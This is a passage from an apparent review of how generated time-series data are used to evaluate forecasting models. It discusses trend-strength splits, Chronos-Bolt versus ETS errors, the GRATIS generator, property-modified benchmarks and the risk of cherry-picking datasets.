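$$F_T = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the remainder}}{\text{variance of trend plus remainder}}\right).$$

If the trend has four times the variance of the remainder and the two are uncorrelated, the trend strength is 0.8. Cherif split the series at the median strength, 0.816. The errors below are mean absolute errors, divided by the error on the training data of a forecast that repeats the last season.

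| Method | Weaker trends | Stronger trends |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | 1.671 | 1.641 |
| Theta | 1.183 | 1.491 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.982 | 1.393 |

Chronos-Bolt's advantage over ETS is significant for weaker trends (p = 0.002) but not for stronger ones (p = 0.181). This matches the prediction from the generated series, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker than it appears from these averages.

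On the eight datasets with weaker trends, Chronos-Bolt's average error is 1.30 lower than that of ETS, but two datasets, Taylor and GasRateCO2, account for most of that gap. Without them the gap is 0.16, compared with 0.12 on the eleven datasets with stronger trends. On Taylor, ETS has an error of 5.67 and Theta 0.89, so ETS probably failed there for some reason other than extrapolating a slope. On GasRateCO2, ETS has an error of 6.89 and every other method is close to 3. Chronos-Bolt still beats ETS more often when trends are weaker, on seven of the eight datasets compared with five of the eleven with stronger trends.

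The measure of trend strength is another problem, because it detects slow movement but not whether the movement will continue. The generated trends are built to continue. The exchange rates have a trend strength of 0.994, but exchange rates behave much like random walks, and the six methods' errors on them all lie between 2.74 and 2.90.

Cherif also reports that choosing a method by trend strength did not beat using Chronos-Bolt for every series, so the proposed selection rule has no demonstrated benefit yet. The study has one author and covers only small versions of one model family. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also found the weakness on exponential growth in Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, so it is not limited to that family.

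### Can generated data be made realistic enough?

Researchers have tried to make generated series more realistic by taking the generator's parameters from real measurements, as Haque and colleagues did with recordings of pulse and heart activity. This keeps the frequencies and amplitudes within a plausible range, but the signal formulas still limit the shapes. For example, a sum of two phase-modulated sine waves is smooth and lacks the sharp spike that a normal electrocardiogram has at every heartbeat. The team also filtered the pulse signals before fitting and drew new parameters uniformly from the fitted ranges, so some combinations may never occur in a patient. Running the same twelve models on the original recordings would show how much these simplifications matter.

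In *GRATIS*, Kang, Hyndman and Li (2019) instead tried to cover the whole variety of real series. Their generator chooses at random between several autoregressive rules at each step, which allows heavy tails and volatility that depends on past values. For example, suppose two rules are equally likely, one giving 0.9 times the last value and the other −0.3 times, both with noise of variance 0.1. The best forecast is 0.3 times the last value. After a value of 0, the next value has variance 0.1, but after a value of 2 it has variance 1.54, because the two rules then have means of 1.8 and −0.6.

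Kang and colleagues generated 90,000 series and described each by 26 features, such as trend strength and spikiness. They projected the series onto a plane divided into 900 cells and counted the cells that contained real series from the M4 forecasting competition but no generated ones. The share of such cells was 3.0% for monthly data and lower for yearly, quarterly and weekly data. This shows that the generated series have wide coverage, but their distribution may still differ from that of the real ones, because one generated series is enough to cover a cell and the projection loses some of the differences between series.

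Their forecasting experiment is stronger evidence. They applied nine methods, most of them classical, to generated series and trained a model to predict each method's error from a series' features. They then used the model to choose a method for each of the 2,829 yearly, quarterly and monthly series in the M3 competition, without training it on any real series. The chosen methods had a median scaled error of 0.831, compared with 0.855 for ARIMA, the best single method. Weighting the nine forecasts according to their predicted errors lowered the median to 0.807, while a simple average gave 0.872.

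The generated series evidently contained useful information about which method suits which kind of real series, even without being good models of individual series. When Kang and colleagues fitted their generator's formula to each yearly M3 series and used it to forecast, the median error was 2.311, much worse than the 1.713 from choosing among the nine methods.

Researchers can also start from real data and change one property. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) do this for eight properties, including trends, changing seasonality and delayed links between channels. For a trend, they estimate the slope of a real series, make it steeper by a random factor, and check that the result still looks plausible. A model then forecasts both versions, and they compare the change in its forecast with the change in the true values. If a steeper trend raises the next three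 true values by 1, 2 and 3 but the forecasts by only 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the error is 0.5, compared with 1 for a model whose forecasts don't change at all.

The modified series mostly keep the unusual values, calendar effects and noise of the originals, which no GP testbed can offer. Zhang and colleagues report that models chosen for a particular property beat the leaderboard's top overall model on real data with that property. However, the steeper trend continues into the forecast period by design, so the test penalises cautious trend forecasts, even though these may be appropriate for many real trends.

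Defenders of testbeds can also reply that real benchmarks are a narrow sample too. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 methods on 13 datasets in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. By choosing four datasets, about as many as most papers use, a researcher could make 46% of the methods look like the best and put 77% in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. These results are a good reason to put less trust in rankings on a few real datasets, but they don't make rankings on generated data any more trustworthy.

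### What a generated result can support

Tests on generated series are most convincing when a model fails them. If a trained model misses a clean, predictable pattern by a wide margin over many draws and training runs, it doesn't handle that pattern in general, even if the pattern is unrealistic. How much the failure matters in practice depends on how common the pattern is in the user's data. Success proves less, because a model that continues a clean cycle may still lose it among trends and noise. Real data can also suggest what to test. According to *LiveHouse-TS*, pretrained forecasters often adapt too late when live data change, and testers could measure the delay on a generated series with a break at a known time.

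Showing that a design feature causes a failure requires more evidence. The experimenter has to change that feature alone and, ideally, explain why it has this effect. Instance normalisation has been studied in both ways: Hankemeier and Schilling switched it on and off in TimeFlex, and the algebra of linear models shows exactly which forecasts it rules out. With such an explanation, one can also predict when the effect should reverse, as it appears to on Weather. The effect depends on whether the level of the series drifts or returns to its mean, which a user can check before choosing a model. Most comparisons of whole architectures can't show which feature caused a failure, because the models differ in many features at once.

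Predicting which model will rank higher on a particular real dataset is much less reliable. With GP-TimeSet, the correlations range from −0.07 to 0.75, and a user can't tell from the generated data alone where in that range a dataset will fall. Anyone with enough history can get a better answer by training the candidates on the older part of their own series and testing them on several later periods. Rankings on generated series are more useful when the history is too short for this, especially if the generator covers series with similar features.
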